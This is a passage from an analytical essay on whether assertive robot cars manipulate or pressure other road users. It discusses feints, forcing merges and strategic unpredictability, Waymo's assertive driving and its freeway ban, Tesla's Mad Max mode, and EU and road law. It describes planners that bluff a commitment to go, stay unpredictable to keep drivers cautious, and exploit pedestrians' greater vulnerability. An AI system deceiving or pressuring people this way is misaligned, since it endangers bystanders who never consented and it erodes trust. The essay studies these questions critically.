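Some philosophers handle such cases without requiring an intention to mislead. Michael Klenk defines manipulation partly as not caring whether an influence shows people good reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view that designers are at fault if they take too little care to avoid manipulative behaviour. On either view, a company could be responsible for bluffing that nobody planned if it rewarded its cars for progress and never checked why drivers were giving way.

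### Robotic nudges

A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people make better choices. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is nudging customers towards it. *Robotic Nudges* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2015) discusses whether companion robots should nudge their users to be more ethical. It uses the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate how a robot might encourage "socially just" tendencies.

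A robot might influence someone to benefit that person, society or its own passenger. In the 2016 highway test, the robot merged ahead of drivers to slow them down. Doing the same to a driver speeding past a school might benefit society, but it wouldn't be a nudge because the driver couldn't safely ignore it.

A good purpose doesn't settle whether the influence is acceptable. Philosophers still disagree about nudges that benefit the people they influence, partly because some work through biases that people don't notice. A companion robot's user also has a continuing relationship with the robot and may be able to change its settings, while a driver in the lane next to a self-driving car has no such relationship and can't change the car's settings.

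### Four cases

The table applies three of these accounts to things a robot car might do.

| What the robot does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges so that a driver must brake | No | No | Yes, or coercion |
| Backs up to wave a driver through | Partly | No, if it then waits | No |
| Feigns a commitment to go | Yes | Yes | Only apparent |
| Stays unpredictable to keep its influence | Partly | No, if the driver judges the risk correctly | Yes |

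The accounts differ most on the merge. A driver who has to brake can see what is happening, so the influence isn't hidden, as Susser and colleagues' definition requires. Joseph Raz holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, corrupts how a person chooses without interfering with their options. The merge interferes with the driver's options but doesn't corrupt how they choose, so it isn't manipulation on his account either. Under a pressure account, the merge would be manipulative if the driver could refuse with only modest consequences, and coercive if the only alternative was a crash. A rule against manipulation alone could therefore permit the most physically dangerous of the four behaviours.

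Backing up also changes the driver's situation, but by making it safer for the driver to go first. On Carroll and colleagues' dimensions, the robot would have an incentive and intent, but would not harm that driver. The result is less clear if the robot backs towards someone behind it, or if the driver takes the movement as a promise to wait and the robot then replans and goes.

The feint is the clearest case of manipulation, and it uses the same method as the deceptive motion researchers have tested with robot arms. But it may be safer than an honest merge. Suppose 10% of drivers don't yield, either because they haven't noticed the robot or because they refuse to. If the robot is committed, drivers average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If it is bluffing and can pull back in time, they average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Anyone who objects to the bluff therefore needs a reason other than physical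 harm, such as respect for people's judgement or the need for drivers to trust one another's movements.

Creeping forward to see what a driver will do can look exactly like a feint. One difference is that a contingency planner that needs the information would still creep if the driver understood that the robot hadn't decided whether to go, while a planner that relies on the driver believing the robot is committed would not.

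Whether the unpredictable robot counts as manipulative depends on how much the driver would need to know for the influence to be fair. In the earlier example, where the robot goes in one encounter out of four, a driver who knows the odds still waits every time, so knowing the robot's policy doesn't remove the influence. But a driver who knew the robot's next move would go three times out of four, which would raise the driver's average from 0.25 to 2.5 and the robot's from 0.75 to 1.5.

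In poker or football, people accept that opponents will try to be hard to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games may not be wrong at all. Drivers haven't agreed to such a game, and they rely on anticipating one another. A robot that hides its next move to keep people cautious uses a real risk of collision to pressure them, even if it never causes a false belief.

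### Waymo's more assertive cars

Companies that run robot cars have to make these choices in practice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was long known for very cautious driving. SFist (June 2025) summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. SFist noted that most human drivers do this, though it is technically against the rules.

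*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported in December that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and said cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

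Bindley also collected accounts from people who had encountered the cars. One pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. A passenger said the cars now drove closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

Ludwick's statement is good evidence that Waymo changed its aims, but the individual accounts don't show how often its cars behave this way or that the cars plan around people's reactions. A predict-then-plan car with smaller safety margins could pull away behind a pedestrian the same way. Some reported behaviour, such as an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in September 2025, breaks a traffic rule without necessarily pressuring anyone.

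The available crash figures don't suggest that Waymo's driving has become more dangerous overall. In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. These figures can't show whether the cars became pushier, because they leave out pedestrians who stepped back and drivers who braked in time.

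In November 2026, police on Interstate 280 near San Francisco were holding traffic back so that workers could clear debris, and edging forward was plainly wrong. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video from 6 November in which a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the police vehicles, then hesitated. Officers closed the opening and the car fell back.

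Testing whether a gap will stay open can be reasonable when negotiating with another driver. But here the officers had authority to stop traffic, so the car should have stayed behind them whether or not there was room. The video doesn't show why the car moved, and the software may not have recognised the police operation at all.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency cited the police incident and repeated entries into active construction zones. It didn't cite assertive driving towards other motorists. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company issued a recall on 20 November to correct how its cars handled closed freeway lanes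 and manually controlled junctions.

### Tesla's selectable driving styles

Tesla lets the driver choose how assertively its Full Self-Driving system drives. In October 2025, it added a style called Mad Max, which has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than an existing style called Hurry, according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025).

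In *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (24 October 2025), Reuters reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" mode. Some drivers had said on social media that the mode could exceed speed limits. The agency said that the human driver remained fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

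NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the investigation covered 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures are for Full Self-Driving as a whole, so they don't show whether the new style is more dangerous than the others.

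A selectable driving style lets one person decide how much pressure the car puts on everyone nearby. A user who selects Mad Max may get home sooner, but the drivers the car cuts in front of have no say in the setting. If users are held responsible for how the car drives, they have a reason to avoid illegal speeds, but much less reason to avoid legal merges that make others brake.

Tesla also runs robotaxis. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The record lists an estimated 1,000 cars and four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition, and opening it doesn't mean the agency has found the allegation true.

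### The case for assertive robots

In the merge game, the total payoff is the same whichever side goes first, so the case for assertiveness depends on situations outside the game.

One is a stand-off, in which everyone gets 0. Another is a queue behind the robot. Suppose three cars are waiting behind the robot, and each of the four vehicles loses 2 points if the robot goes second. Going first then saves them 8 points in total, while the driver in the gap loses 2. The balance changes again if that driver also has a queue behind them.

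Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and a human driver would go around the truck. A passenger told Bindley that she was once stuck in a Waymo behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She had avoided taking the cars downtown until they became more agile.

Hesitation can also be dangerous to whoever is behind, because a driver may not expect the car in front to brake when most people would take the gap. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Engadget, 2026) cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. It also cites a TechCrunch report that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing the cars.

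That is evidence that needless braking hurts people, but not that pushier merging would prevent it. A car that brakes for debris that isn't there has a perception problem. Engadget also describes robotaxis blocking traffic after system malfunctions and power cuts, which a bolder planner wouldn't fix either.

The best argument for assertiveness may be that people already share roads by sometimes yielding and sometimes going first. Drivers at a four-way stop expect each other to go in turn, and a car that keeps waiting leaves the others unsure when to go. A robot that goes when its turn comes is easier to understand than one that always yields. This argument supports a robot taking a turn that others recognise as its own, but not taking someone else's.

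### The case against them

People near a robotaxi, unlike its passengers, didn't choose the service. A Los Angeles Times column, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), describes Santa Monica residents who complained about beeping and humming day and night from cars using charging stations. By June 2026, the city and Waymo had sued each other. Like pushy driving, the noise burdens people who get nothing in return, though it isn't a form of pressure.

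Human drivers don't ask bystanders for consent either, and people accept some risk from strangers who follow roughly the same rules. The objection is therefore strongest when a company changes its cars' behaviour without telling the public. The pedestrian in Bindley's article did not realise the programming had changed until the car accelerated behind him.

A company also uses one policy across its whole fleet. An aggressive human driver affects only the people they meet, but a software update can shorten the gap that every car in a fleet leaves. Waymo had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone in November 2026. The same central control lets a company correct a fault in every car at once, as in a recall.

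A recognisable fleet can also gain a reputation that individual drivers can't. If people learn that a certain kind of car always goes first, they will give way before it has to push. The fleet then becomes the leader in each merge without making a manoeuvre that looks aggressive, so someone judging encounters one at a time would miss its influence.

An assertive robot poses a greater risk to people who react slowly. With the following-distance rule and speeds used earlier, a driver who responds in half a second needs a gap of 14.1 metres, and one who takes a full second needs 22.8 metres. A robot that merges 15 metres ahead leaves enough room for the first driver but not the second, and it may have no way to distinguish them.

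A planner that models influence accurately may push hardest against the people with the most to lose. Suppose a pedestrian has the same payoffs as the driver in the merge game, but a collision is worth −30 instead of −10. With β = 0.1, the pedestrian yields 96% of the time when the robot goes, compared with 75% for the driver. Going is then worth 2.44 to the robot instead of −0.25, while waiting is still worth 0.57, so the robot goes ahead of the pedestrian but waits for the driver.

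The robot therefore waits for the driver and goes ahead of the pedestrian. To make it wait for both, its designers would have to set the robot's own penalty for hitting the pedestrian above about 53. The pedestrian really is more likely to give way, so the prediction isn't at fault. The planner uses the pedestrian's greater vulnerability to go first unless its objective prevents this.

### Obstruction without pressure

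Timid robots can also leave people with no good option. Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, reported in 2019 that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off a busy road. The university paused the trial.

Someone on foot could have stepped up onto the pavement beside the robot, but Ackerman needed the ramp, so the stationary robot put her in much more danger. It could do this without modelling her reaction, misleading her or gaining anything from her difficulty. Accounts of manipulation therefore don't cover this problem, and neither does a definition of pushiness that covers only robots trying to get their way.

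A delivery robot can avoid some of this harm by never waiting on a ramp or in the only clear part of a pavement. It can follow this rule without predicting what any particular person will do. A planner could instead heavily penalize blocking the only accessible route, but its map would have to show that route.

### What the law covers

Right-of-way rules deal mainly with pressure. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries follow, a driver who must give way may not continue if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. Under the UK's Highway Code, drivers changing lanes should make sure they won't force another road user to change course or speed at all.

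Under the convention's wording, a merging robot could expect a driver to slow down slightly, but the Highway Code's wording gives it less reason to plan on that. Neither text covers how a robot should weigh a small delay to one driver against a long queue behind it. Neither bans unpredictability itself, though drivers have separate duties to signal and to avoid dangerous driving.

Enforcement is also harder when nobody is driving. When police stopped the Waymo in San Bruno, an operator apologised through the car's speaker. Bindley reported that officers in California couldn't ticket a driverless car at the time. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

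Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour materially, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

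*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, interprets "purposefully" in terms of incentives and intent like those Carroll and colleagues describe. A system could then meet this condition by planning, without human-like thoughts. The paper accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case.

Of the four cases, the feint comes closest to falling under the ban on manipulative techniques. It misleads drivers into a decision they wouldn't otherwise make, but losing a place in traffic is hardly significant harm. The likelihood of a crash would matter more. A merge that openly forces a driver to brake is more dangerous, but it probably falls outside the ban because the driver understands the choice.

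The ban in Article 5 may not apply to robot cars. Article 2 of the Act leaves most requirements for high-risk AI in motor vehicles to separate vehicle legislation, and it doesn't list Article 5 among the provisions that still apply to such systems.
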